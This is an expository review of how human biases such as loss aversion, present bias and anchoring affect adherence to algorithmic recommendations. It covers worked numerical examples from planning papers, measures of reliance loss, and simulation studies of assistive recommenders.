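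Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that adherence can vary by state and recommended action without making the calculation much harder, but someone has to supply the adherence rates, which may mean learning them from data. Adherence could also change when the recommended policy changes, but they conjecture that modeling this would make the problem intractable.

### Judging each step separately

Loss aversion can also do more damage in a sequence if people judge every step on its own. Suppose an algorithm recommends a bet that wins 200 or loses 100 with equal probability, and the person can take it twice. Their loss-aversion factor is 2.5 and, as before, loss aversion is the only bias. A single bet scores

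½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25

so the person refuses it. When the second bet comes up, they do the same sum and refuse again. Taken together, though, the two bets offer a 25% chance of winning 400, a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 25% chance of losing 200:

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = 25

The same person would therefore accept a policy of taking both bets. Each bet is worth 50 on average, so if the goal is to maximize average winnings, judging the two bets separately leads to an outcome loss of 100. With ten bets, the loss is 500. A person who judged all ten together would score them at 444, close to their average value of 500, because the chance of losing money overall is only 17%.

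Economists call this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation myopic loss aversion. A win can make up for a loss only if the person counts the two together. When loss aversion is the only bias, the score for several bets judged together is never lower than the sum of their separate scores. But a person would reject each of these bets alone and accept them together only with a loss-aversion factor between 2 and 3. At 1.955, the average that Brown and colleagues found, the person would narrowly accept each bet on its own, with a score of 2.25, so judging the bets separately would not change the choice.

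How often people evaluate their results may depend on what the algorithm shows them. They may be more likely to judge each step separately, rather than the whole sequence, if it reports a gain or loss after every step instead of forecasting the policy's total return.

Lepel and Barakat assume that people judge the total reward over the sequence, which makes it harder to find the policy that a loss-averse person would prefer. Standard planning methods use the Bellman equation, which splits the return from a state into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. The prospect-theory value of a total does not split this way, because the effect of a loss depends on whether earlier gains offset it.

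When only one of the bets is left, a person whose running total is 0 refuses it, as before. But a person who has won 100 is choosing between keeping the 100 and an even chance of ending with 300 or 0. This person accepts because no outcome is a loss and the average is 150. Both people face the same bet, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot give both the action they prefer.

Lepel and Barakat proved that a policy for such a person needs only the current state, the step number and the running total. They also found that distorted probabilities create the need to choose some actions at random. With accurate probabilities, a policy without randomness would be good enough, whatever the shape of the value function.

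### Changing plans partway through

Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. Ordinary discounting also reduces the weight of later rewards, but by the same proportion at every step, so a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. A present-biased person may abandon a plan even though nothing has changed.

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose arrows are actions, each with a cost. A person must get from a start node s to a goal node t. At each node, they count the cost of the next action in full and multiply all later costs by β, a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β in the anchoring model). They choose the path that seems to have the lowest total cost, take its first step, then recalculate. They never foresee that they will change their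 mind. No algorithm gives advice in this model, but the paths could also represent recommended policies.

One of Kleinberg and Oren's graphs has three paths. The actions on s–a–b–t cost 16, 2 and 2, those on s–c–d–t cost 8 each, and those on s–c–e–t cost 8, 2 and 16. With β at ½, the costs look like this:

| Path | True cost | Apparent cost at s | Apparent remaining cost at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 20 | 18 | – |
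| s–c–d–t | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 26 | 17 | 10 |

At s, the person plans to take s–c–d–t because its first step costs less than the first step of the best path. At c, the next step towards e costs only 2, so the person changes plan and ends up with a total cost of 26, an outcome loss of 6. If the person had to commit to a whole path at s, they could not change plan at c, and the total cost would be 24. The remaining loss of 4 would come from the mistake at s.

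In this graph, anyone with a milder bias (β above ⅔) takes the best path, and anyone with a stronger bias (β below ⅔) takes a path whose edges total 26. Everyone in the more biased group sets out to follow s–c–d–t, but nobody completes it. Asking people which policy they intend to follow could therefore give a misleading picture of the one they will adopt.

The loss can be far larger when people have many chances to put something off. Kleinberg and Oren start from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who for months planned each day to send a parcel the next day. In their harsher version, finishing the task today has a cost of 1, waiting adds no cost, and the cost of finishing is multiplied by 1.9 each day. With β at ½, finishing tomorrow looks like a cost of ½ × 1.9 = 0.95, so the person waits. The next day both numbers are 1.9 times as large, and the person waits again. After ten days,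 when waiting is no longer possible, the cost is 613. A weak bias has the same effect if the cost grows more slowly. With β at 0.9 and a growth rate of 10% per step, the person's cost after 50 steps is 117 times the lowest possible.

In the worst case, the ratio of a present-biased person's total effort to the minimum possible effort grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kleinberg and Oren proved that a ratio this large occurs only in graphs that contain a large copy of the parcel problem, a long chain of stages that each offer a way to finish.

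*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact version of this result. If a graph contains no such chain of k stages, even after merging neighbouring nodes and ignoring the direction of the arrows, the ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2). The three-path graph contains no chain of four stages, so with β at ½ its ratio can be at most 4, whatever its costs. Its actual ratio is 26/20, or 1.3. A designer worried about present bias should therefore look for places where a recommended policy lets people repeatedly postpone the same costly step.

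### Removing options

Present-biased people can gain from losing an option, although people who stick to their plans never can. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a student taking a three-week course that requires two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. The reward for completing the course is 16, but because β is ½, the student values it at 8 until receiving it. The student can quit at any time.

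In week one, the student does no project and plans to do one in each of the remaining weeks, which seems to require a total effort of 1 + ½ × (4 + 4) = 5. In week two, doing one project now and one later seems to require 4 + ½ × 4 = 6, while leaving both for the last week seems to require 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so the student waits. In week three, the two projects require an effort of 9, which is more than 8, and the student drops out after two weeks of wasted effort.

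If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, the student can no longer leave both until the end. Doing one project in week two still looks worthwhile, with a perceived effort of 6 and a perceived reward of 8, and so does doing the other in week three, when the perceived effort is 4. The student finishes both projects and gets a reward of 16 for a total effort of 9.

It might seem that the designer should go further and leave only the best path, but people sometimes need an option that they will never use. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?*, describe a PhD student with β at ⅓ and a reward of 24, which counts as 8. All the student's routes begin with a task that costs 6. After that there are three ways to finish:

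- three tasks that cost 2 each;
- a task that costs 1, then one that costs 6;
- the same task that costs 1, then one that costs 3 and one that costs 7.

The supervisor most wants the student to do the task that costs 6. If that route is the only one, its cost looks like 6 + ⅓ × (1 + 6) = 8⅓ at the start, and the student never begins. With all three routes open, the student begins because the cost of the route with three equal tasks looks like exactly 8, but later switches twice and ends up on the longest route. Removing only the task that costs 3 solves the problem. The student then starts, intending to do the three equal tasks, switches once and completes the task the supervisor most wants done.

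This solution serves the supervisor better than the student, whose total cost is 13 when the minimum is 12. Kleinberg and Oren acknowledge that offering such an option can be deceptive, but they also see harmless cases. For example, someone may start the violin because they wrongly believe they will do the work to become a concert violinist, and still be glad they learned to play. The same question of deception arises when a designer keeps a policy in a recommended set only because it makes people more willing to start.

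Tang, Teng and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find which options to remove so that the person reaches the goal, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the graph grows. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, studied solutions that leave the person few or no choices. If the designer wants to leave only a single path, a fast method can find one that works or show that none exists. Allowing even one point where the person has a choice makes the problem NP-complete, and so hard in the same sense. However, their proof relies on enormous differences between costs. The problem is manageable when the costs are whole numbers of moderate size and the number of choice points is fixed.

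It is also hard to approximate the smallest reward that would keep the person going if the designer removed the right options. Fomin and Strømme cite a result by Albers and Kraft that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor of √n/3 of that reward, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. For a graph with 900 nodes, that factor is 10.

Belova and colleagues studied the problem of a designer who wants the person to complete particular tasks but can remove only a few options. The problem is hard even with a single required task, but it becomes tractable if no path has many steps, or if the graph has few loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows).

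These results matter less for small problems. With 12 removable actions there are only 4,096 combinations, so a computer could simulate the person's choices under each one. Not knowing the person's β is likely to be the bigger obstacle, because a deadline that helps one person may make another quit.

Splitting a task into steps can also work, and it can work for many people at once. Kleinberg and Oren worked out the best way to split a task for a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the task takes 12 units of effort and brings a reward worth 16 units. By their formulas, only 25% of people complete it in one step. If the designer splits it into a first step that takes 4 units and a second that takes 8, 50% complete it, and the best split into four steps raises this to 71%. Everyone who takes the first step under these splits also finishes, so nobody wastes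 effort.

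## How the loss in outcomes is measured

In the models above, the returns and biases are known. Researchers studying real people usually have to estimate the returns, then rule out good reasons for a choice before attributing it to a bias.

### Two parts of the shortfall

People can fall short of the best possible return because the recommended set leaves out the best policy, or because they do not adopt the best policy in the set:

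total shortfall = (best possible − best in the set) + (best in the set − adopted)

The second bracket is the outcome loss. Suppose the best possible policy returns 100, the best in the set 96, the adopted policy 84 and the person's baseline policy 70. The total shortfall is 16, of which 4 arises because the set lacks the best possible policy and 12 because the person didn't adopt the best policy in the set. The person still gains 14 over the baseline, so a study that compared the adopted policy only with the baseline would miss the loss of 12.

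When the algorithm offers a set of actions at each step, "best in the set" means the best policy someone could build from those actions. The outcome loss can be negative when people can refuse the recommendation. For example, a doctor who has information the algorithm lacks might reach a return of 98, for a loss of −2.

Decision theorists call the total shortfall regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews work that defines the regret of a recommendation as the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the recommended one, which is 4 in the example. This measure assumes that people follow the recommendation.

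A designer can often reduce one part of the shortfall by increasing the other. In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues tested, a setting between 0 and 1 controlled how many burning tiles players could choose from. Near 0, players could pick only the tile the program ranked highest, so their choice could not add to the shortfall. At 1, they could pick any burning tile, so the whole shortfall came from their choice. At the best setting, which was close to 0, players did about 30% better than with a free choice and about 2% better than the program alone.

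### The goal has to come from outside

All these returns depend on the reward, which cannot be inferred from people's behaviour without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function (what the person wants) plus a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the biases. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

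The person whose policy returned 84 might be perfectly rational and want exactly the actions they took, in which case there is no loss. They might also want nothing and act from habit, or want the opposite and get every decision wrong. Watching them for longer does not show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because these strange explanations are simpler than realistic ones.

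A researcher therefore has to set the participants' goal or ask them what it is. A researcher who sets the goal also has to make sure that the participants' pay matches it. Straitouri and colleagues measured the average score but doubled the pay of the top 10% of players, which could make a risky strategy attractive even if it lowered the average.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many studies report how often people agree with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found eight that reported this rate and eight that reported how often people switched their decision after seeing the advice. Neither rate measures whether the advice was right. Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision anyway, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these are not evidence of reliance.

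Suppose a doctor and an AI each make 200 yes-or-no decisions about treatment. We can set aside the 100 on which they agree. In the other 100, exactly one of them is right. Sixty of these patients are typical, and for them the AI is right 80% of the time. The other 40 are unusual, and for them the AI is right only 30% of the time. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart should follow the AI for typical patients and their own judgment for unusual ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right decisions out of these 100.

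Ten of the 22 studies in the review used two measures that cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that people accept when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that they reject when their first answer was right. The ideal doctor scores 48/60, or 80%, on the first and 28/40, or 70%, on the second. The other 24 decisions count as 12 cases of over-reliance and 12 of under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have expected to do better.

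### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's own answer and the AI's. They calculate three numbers before looking at what people did:

- The rational baseline is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or never following it. In the example, these give 60 and 40 right decisions, so the baseline is 60.
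- The rational benchmark is the best result from deciding case by case, which is 76.
- The difference, here 16, is the most that combining the two can add.

They then measure the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The ideal level here is 60%. Suppose a real doctor follows the AI for 55 typical and 25 unusual patients, a level of 80%, and gets 63 decisions right. A rational doctor who had to follow the AI 80 times would do so for all 60 typical patients and 20 unusual ones, and would get 68 right. The loss then has two parts, each as a share of the possible gain:

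reliance loss = (76 − 68) / 16 = 0.50

discrimination loss = (68 − 63) / 16 = 0.31

The first comes from following the AI too often, and the second from following it for the wrong patients. The two can vary independently:

| Doctor | Follows the AI | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60% | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| The doctor above | 80% | 63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
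| Always follows | 100% | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follows at random | 60% | 52 | 0 | 1.50 |

The last doctor has exactly the right reliance level and the worst results.

Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs because a wrong reliance level can be harmless. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right in every case, how often the person follows the AI makes no difference to the payoff.

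Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI help with questions from the US law school admission test. Bansal's team suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because these made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

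In the second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. When people override the AI in such an experiment, they are usually wrong, so it is a poor guide to settings where people know something useful.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy did not clearly differ in the original analysis between people who saw the AI's prediction straight away and those who answered before seeing it and could then revise. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss, roughly as one would expect from anchoring.

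The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. In that situation, Guo and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the rational decision maker knows how each case turned out. No real person could meet that standard, and it can exaggerate the discrimination loss. They also calculated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held.

Their framework has other limits:

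- It requires the person's answer before they see the advice, and asking for that answer may change what they do next.
- It allows only two choices, so a doctor who settles on a dose between their own and the AI's does not fit.
- Discrimination loss does not distinguish people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves.
- It covers one decision at a time.

Later work drops the two-way choice. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much a rational decision maker would gain by combining people's actual decisions with a given piece of information. A large gain means that people are not making full use of that information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also measures how much adding people's decisions to the AI's predictions would raise the payoff. Any gain means that the decisions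 contain information the predictions lack. Both calculations assume a rational decision maker, and real people may gain much less.

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers only check whether people do better with the AI than alone, without measuring reliance. In the first example, this comparison would show the gain of 14 but not the loss of 12.

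### Overrides and private information

The ideal doctor in the example overrides the AI in 40 of 100 disagreements. The doctor is right in 28 of those 40 cases, while the AI's advice would have been right in 12. An observer whose data did not separate typical from unusual patients would see only that the AI was right 60% of the time, and might call every override a mistake.

A statistical test can check for private information of this kind. If doctors used only the data behind an algorithm's score, their decisions among patients with identical data would be unrelated to how those patients later fared. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applied a test based on this idea to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. It found strong evidence that the doctors used valuable information that a common risk score lacked. But doctors can have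 private information and still make biased decisions, so a positive result does not justify any particular override.

### What random presentation can establish

The effect of a description is easier to isolate. Suppose an algorithm recommends two policies with returns of 50 and 40, and each person sees one of two equivalent descriptions, chosen at random. Under the first description, 70% adopt the better policy, for an average return of 47. Under the second, 50% do, for an average of 45. The second description lowers adoption of the better policy by 20 percentage points, and the policies' returns differ by 10, so the average return is lower by 0.2 × 10 = 2. Private information and personal goals cannot explain the difference, because random assignment makes them the same on average in both groups.

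The experiment explains only part of the loss. If everyone had adopted the better policy, the average outcome would have been 50, so the loss is 3 under the first description and 5 under the second. The loss of 3 under the first description could come from a bias that affects both groups equally, from different goals or from private information. The 20% is also a net figure. If the second description led 25% of people to reject the better policy and another 5% to adopt it, the averages would be the same.

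The descriptions must also give people the same information. Labelling one policy "recommended" adds information about it, so a shift towards that policy may be sensible.

Even when nobody has stated a goal, researchers can still learn something about what people want from an experiment like this. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. Assuming the default never makes anyone choose the opposite option, 40% would allow it under either rule, 35% would refuse under either rule, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40/75) want to allow it.

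The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could be in favour. If some customers react against the default, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose consistently are choosing what they want. This assumption is wrong if another bias affects them under both defaults, as when present-biased people pick the smaller, earlier payment whichever option is the default.

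*Time is Knowledge* (2024) compares two methods of predicting what people would choose if there were no default. The second uses how long people take to choose. For a choice about vaccination, the methods predicted that 31.5% and 33.8% of people, respectively, would stay unvaccinated. A simple average of the shares who stayed unvaccinated under the two defaults gave 32.3%, so the more elaborate methods made little difference in this case.

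### When one decision affects the next

Counting overrides cannot measure the loss in a sequence of decisions, because the effect of each override depends on the person's other decisions. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example, refusing the second recommendation worsens the outcome by 0.50 if the person followed the first, but improves it by 0.50 if they refused the first.

One exact way to divide the loss among choices is to compare the best return still possible before and after each one. Someone who refuses the first recommendation and follows the second reduces the best possible return from 0.55 to 0.50 and then to 0, so the two steps lose 0.05 and 0.50, which add up to the total shortfall of 0.55. If chance also affects the outcome, the losses add up on average. This method assumes that the best choices will follow each step. If a person follows the advice into an unfamiliar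 state and mishandles it, the method counts the whole loss at the second step, even though for that person the first step was the mistake.

Researchers also never see what would have happened if people had chosen differently. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) deals with this by randomly choosing the cases in which the human sees the AI's recommendation, while the human still makes every decision. Applying its method to ordinary records instead of a randomised trial requires the further assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both who got the advice and the outcome. In a long treatment, researchers would also have to randomise by patient rather than by decision, because advice given on the first day affects the patient's condition on the second.

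Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from records of people who followed another. Tang and colleagues used it to evaluate their sepsis lists. One common version gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment was more likely under the new policy than under the doctors' own. It is less reliable for long plans because few patients received every treatment in the plan. Suppose the new policy prescribes one dose at each step, and the doctors gave that dose half the time. After ten steps, only about one patient in 1,024 would have received every prescribed dose. The estimate would then depend on about 20 of Tang and colleagues' 20,940 patients.

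Another version fits a model of the disease and simulates the missing outcomes, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model. Neither version corrects for reasons the doctors did not record. Old records also cannot show how doctors would choose from a new list.

### When people change with exposure

People may also treat the hundredth recommendation differently from the first. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects to measure at any point in a trial. Suppose that in week ten, doctors make the right decision 70% of the time if they have never had advice, 78% if they get it for the first time that week, 74% if they have had it all along, and 66% if they have just lost it.

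| Effect | Comparison | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First advice against none | +8 |
| Habituation | Advice all along against first advice | −4 |
| Global | Advice all along against none | +4 |
| Skilling | Advice just withdrawn against none | −4 |

A trial that measured only the global effect would show a benefit of 4 points, but not that the benefit had halved with use or that doctors had become worse at deciding alone. The negative habituation effect could mean that doctors had come to accept everything or ignore everything, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

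Many trials randomly give or withhold advice for each decision, so every doctor makes some decisions with advice and some without. This gives a biased estimate of the global effect if habits form. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often as they get used to it. Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time, first use raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and long, constant use adds another 20. Constant advice then raises accuracy by 18 points. A long trial that gives advice in half the cases adds only 10 points of agreement from habit, so it measures an accuracy gain of 12 points. The habit helps in this model because people accept right and wrong advice equally often, but it could do harm if it replaced good private information.

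Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. Some people always get advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. This design can measure all four effects but needs many participants. In simulations of the same model, it needed more than about 175 decision makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the usual design when long use added 20 points, and more than about 833 when it added 10.

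The framework assumes that each decision is about a new patient, so it covers changes in the doctor but not the effect of an early dose on the same patient's later condition. In sepsis care, the doctor and the patient's condition would both be changing at once.

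## Simulations with biased decision makers

Simulations avoid many of these measurement problems. The researcher writes a person's goal and bias into a program, so nobody has to infer them from behaviour. The researcher can also run the same simulated person through the same problem with and without advice, which makes the loss easy to calculate, apart from random variation between runs. But a simulation cannot show whether real people have the bias, or whether they respond to advice as the researcher assumed.

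The simulations below mostly give people one recommendation at a time, which they can refuse. None of them offers a choice among whole policies.

### An assistant that infers goals and biases

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) built an assistant for people who face a new problem and cannot fully describe what they want. At each step, the assistant suggests an action, observes what the person does, and updates its estimates of the person's goal and biases.

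The assistant relies on a model of how people respond to advice. In this model, the person first picks an action of their own, usually one that looks good to them. They then compare it with the suggestion and switch with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where d is how much better the suggestion looks to them, and k is how sensitive they are to the difference. With k at 20, a person switches 88% of the time if the suggestion looks better by 0.1, and 12% of the time if it looks worse by 0.1.

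A refusal could mean that the person doesn't want what the assistant suggested, or that a bias makes a good suggestion look bad. The assistant starts with a probability for each combination of goal and bias, and after each response it raises the probability of the combinations that made that response likely. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to tell goals from biases, but De Peuter and Kaski also told this assistant in advance which forms the goals and biases could take.

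### Planning a day trip

In the first test, simulated people planned a day of sightseeing by adding or removing one place at a time from a list of 100. A trip's value depended on how well the places matched the person's interests, how long the visits lasted and what admission cost. About half the people had an anchoring bias and never considered adding a place more than 500 metres from their current route. These people anchor on their own draft and so reject good advice, whereas people in Rastogi and colleagues' model anchor on the AI's answer and follow its advice too often.

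De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with several forms of automation. Two first learned the person's goal, by watching them plan or asking them to compare pairs of trips, and then planned the trip without them. Another automated by default but could hand a decision back to the person. They counted how many actions and answers each method needed from the person.

Over 75 runs, advice produced significantly better trips than any alternative once the person had acted 18 times. It started slowly because the person had to make every change. A hybrid assistant, which could give advice or change the trip itself, was ahead after 8 actions.

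De Peuter and Kaski's main explanation is that people can reject bad advice, whereas a bad automatic change goes straight into the plan. People lose this protection if a bias makes bad advice attractive to them, but that did not happen in these tests.

Anchoring made advice less useful. When nobody had this bias, advice alone overtook automation after 9 actions instead of 18, and the hybrid was not significantly better than advice alone. The hybrid's benefit in the main test therefore seems to come from bypassing people who refused distant places.

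After two actions, the assistant could infer with 95% accuracy whether a person had the bias. Versions that assumed everyone or nobody had the bias produced significantly worse trips after 11 actions. Before that, the bias hardly mattered because there were still interesting places nearby.

### Managing an inventory

The second test was a business that makes three products. At each of 50 steps, a simulated manager decided how much of each to produce before knowing the demand. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out cost future business. Optimistic managers planned for more than the average demand and pessimistic ones for less. De Peuter and Kaski ran the test 20 times, with these average returns:

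| Help given to the manager | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Automation that could hand decisions back | 163.1 |
| Automation after watching 10 decisions | 165.6 |
| Advice that assumed pessimism | 173.3 |
| Advice combined with automation | 175.0 |
| Advice that assumed no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that assumed optimism | 179.9 |
| Advice that inferred the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knew the true goal | 187.6 |

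Managers without help fell 63.9 points short of automation given their true goal. Advice based on their inferred bias reduced this shortfall to 2.1 points, and advice computed as if they had no bias reduced it to 12.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any advice. Inferring the bias added 10 points, or about 6% of the return, a statistically significant difference.

Advice led to the high return only if the manager made all 50 decisions. A manager with time for only a few did best to automate from the start, using only the assistant's initial assumptions about the goal.

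### Travellers with different decision rules

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 people who follow different decision rules. Utility maximisers choose the option with the highest expected utility, and regret minimisers choose the one they expect to regret least. Prospect-theory travellers weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Satisficers take the first option that is good enough, and habitual travellers repeat their last choice.

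Each day after work, a traveller picks a leisure activity, such as visiting a museum, and sees a recommended place. They either go there or choose a place themselves. The trip's net utility is the benefit of the activity minus the time and money spent on travel.

The standard recommender imitates existing apps and ranks places mainly by ratings, popularity and relevance. Uğurel and Yabe tested two filters that remove places before the ranking:

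- The probability filter keeps a place only if the estimated chance that its net utility is at least zero reaches a threshold.
- The regret filter keeps a place only if its estimated net utility is close enough to that of the best candidate.

If no place passes the filter, the system gives no recommendation. A final version, the ideal recommender, knows every traveller's true preferences. The systems learned from feedback for 59 simulated days, and Uğurel and Yabe measured the results on the 60th, averaged over five runs:

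| Recommender | Mean net utility | Recommendations withheld | Travellers worse off than without it | Travellers better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 100% | – | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 33% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Probability filter, 30% threshold | 0.214 | 56% | 31.4% | 50.4% |
| Probability filter, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 62% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 45% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
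| Ideal | 0.377 | 41% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

Standard recommendations harmed almost as many travellers as they helped. They raised mean utility by 0.037, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.053). The travellers they harmed lost 0.387 on average. The filters closed about half the gap between the standard and ideal recommenders and reduced the number of travellers harmed by about a fifth. Even ideal recommendations left more than a quarter of travellers worse off, partly because they did not account for traffic congestion.

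Utility maximisers did worse on average with standard recommendations than with none. They presumably weighed travel costs well already, while the recommender gave these costs little weight. With either filter, all five types gained on average, and satisficers and prospect-theory travellers gained most.

Ideal recommendations raised mean utility most for prospect-theory travellers (by 0.263) and least for utility maximisers (by 0.091). These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, where ideal recommendations add 0.325 overall, because an average gain cannot exceed the largest group's gain. The ranking of the types may be more reliable than the sizes of their gains.

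Prospect-theory travellers may have gained most because their own choices scored poorly on net utility, the measure Uğurel and Yabe used for everyone. This measure treats loss aversion as a mistake, not as part of what a traveller wants. Their formula for accepting a recommendation includes the place's score and the traveller's trust in platforms, desire for independence and past acceptances, but it has no term for the decision rule. The simulation therefore estimates how much loss-averse people could gain from advice, but not how loss aversion changes which advice they accept.

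The results also do not isolate the effect of withholding advice, because the filters often replaced one recommendation with another. The regret filter withheld less than the probability filters and did slightly better. It worked best when it removed only the places with the highest expected regret, and stricter versions lowered mean utility. The probability filter withheld everything at thresholds of 90% and above, so travellers made their own choices.

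### Learning a person's adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method for suiting advice to a person's adherence requires the designer to know the adherence level. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, proposed an algorithm that learns it during use. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model of the problem. Their version also keeps a running estimate of adherence, θ, which is simply the share of recommendations the person has followed. Someone who has followed 7 out of 10 has an estimated θ of 0.7, and following the next one raises it to 8/11, or 0.73. The algorithm then moves its estimate of an action's value towards

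reward + γ × [θ × (value of the best next action) + (1 − θ) × (value of the baseline next action)]

where γ is the discount factor. Faros and colleagues simulated a shop that orders stock and a machine that needs repairs, with a true adherence of 0.7. In both problems, the algorithm earned more on average than ordinary Q-learning or the baseline policy. When adherence was below 50%, it did only slightly better than the baseline.

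This algorithm assumes that adherence never changes and that the designer already knows the baseline policy. It also requires detecting when the person has followed advice, which is impossible if the advice matches what they would have done anyway.

In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) address these last two problems by inferring the baseline policy and the adherence level together. They calculate the probability of each response from the same mixture of recommended and baseline policies that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use.

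Suppose the assistant suggests going right, which the person would do 20% of the time without advice. If θ is 0.5, the person goes right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If θ is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the assistant initially considers these two values equally likely, seeing the person go right raises its probability that θ is 0.5 to 68%. If the person would nearly always have gone right anyway, seeing this would barely change the estimate.

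Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated people who had to reach a target on a grid but were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. When people accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the method did significantly better than suggesting the best route, and matched an assistant that was given the person's habits and how likely they were to accept advice. In another test, where people became less willing to accept advice over time, an assistant that could stay silent saved its suggestions for the most critical situations.

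People may also have a bias for or against AI before they receive any advice. For the 2025 thesis *Bias-aware Computational Framework of Robot Trust for Human-Robot Teams* (listed in the University of Georgia's *Past Graduates and Archived Theses*), Anusha Challa labelled participants by their initial bias, built a Markov decision process from logs of their actions, and evaluated policies by simulation. Using logs makes the simulated people more realistic, but the simulation still has to predict how participants would behave under a policy they never experienced.

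### When real people differ from the model

A method that works on simulated people may fail if real people do not fit its model. In the day-trip test, for example, the model of people's goals covers their interests and their tolerance for high admission prices, but not a dislike of walking. Someone with a bad knee might refuse every distant place for a good reason. The assistant would probably attribute this to an anchoring bias, and the hybrid version might then add those places itself.

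De Peuter and Kaski did not test for this kind of error. They drew their simulated people from the same model that the assistant used, and acknowledged that nobody is likely to create a perfect model of a human. The inventory results show the effect of some smaller errors. Wrongly assuming that everyone was optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased reduced the return by 5.6 to 12.2, but all three versions still did much better than no advice. In each case, the assistant's model included the right kind of bias and was wrong only about its direction or strength.

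Dieckow and Murena gave their assistant wrong information about adherence and found that overestimating adherence did the most damage. This fits Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result that a designer who knows only a range for adherence should plan for the lowest value. Dieckow and Murena also tested their method on a simulated person who acted at random, which the model did not account for, and the method did about as well as suggesting the best route.

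Uğurel and Yabe ran 35 tests, each changing one setting of their simulation. Both filters beat the standard recommender in 34 of them. In the exception, they doubled the system's uncertainty about travellers, and mean utility with the regret filter fell to 0.065, compared with 0.083 for the standard recommender. The tests varied how the system learned, how it ranked places and what places existed, but they didn't change the travellers' decision rules.

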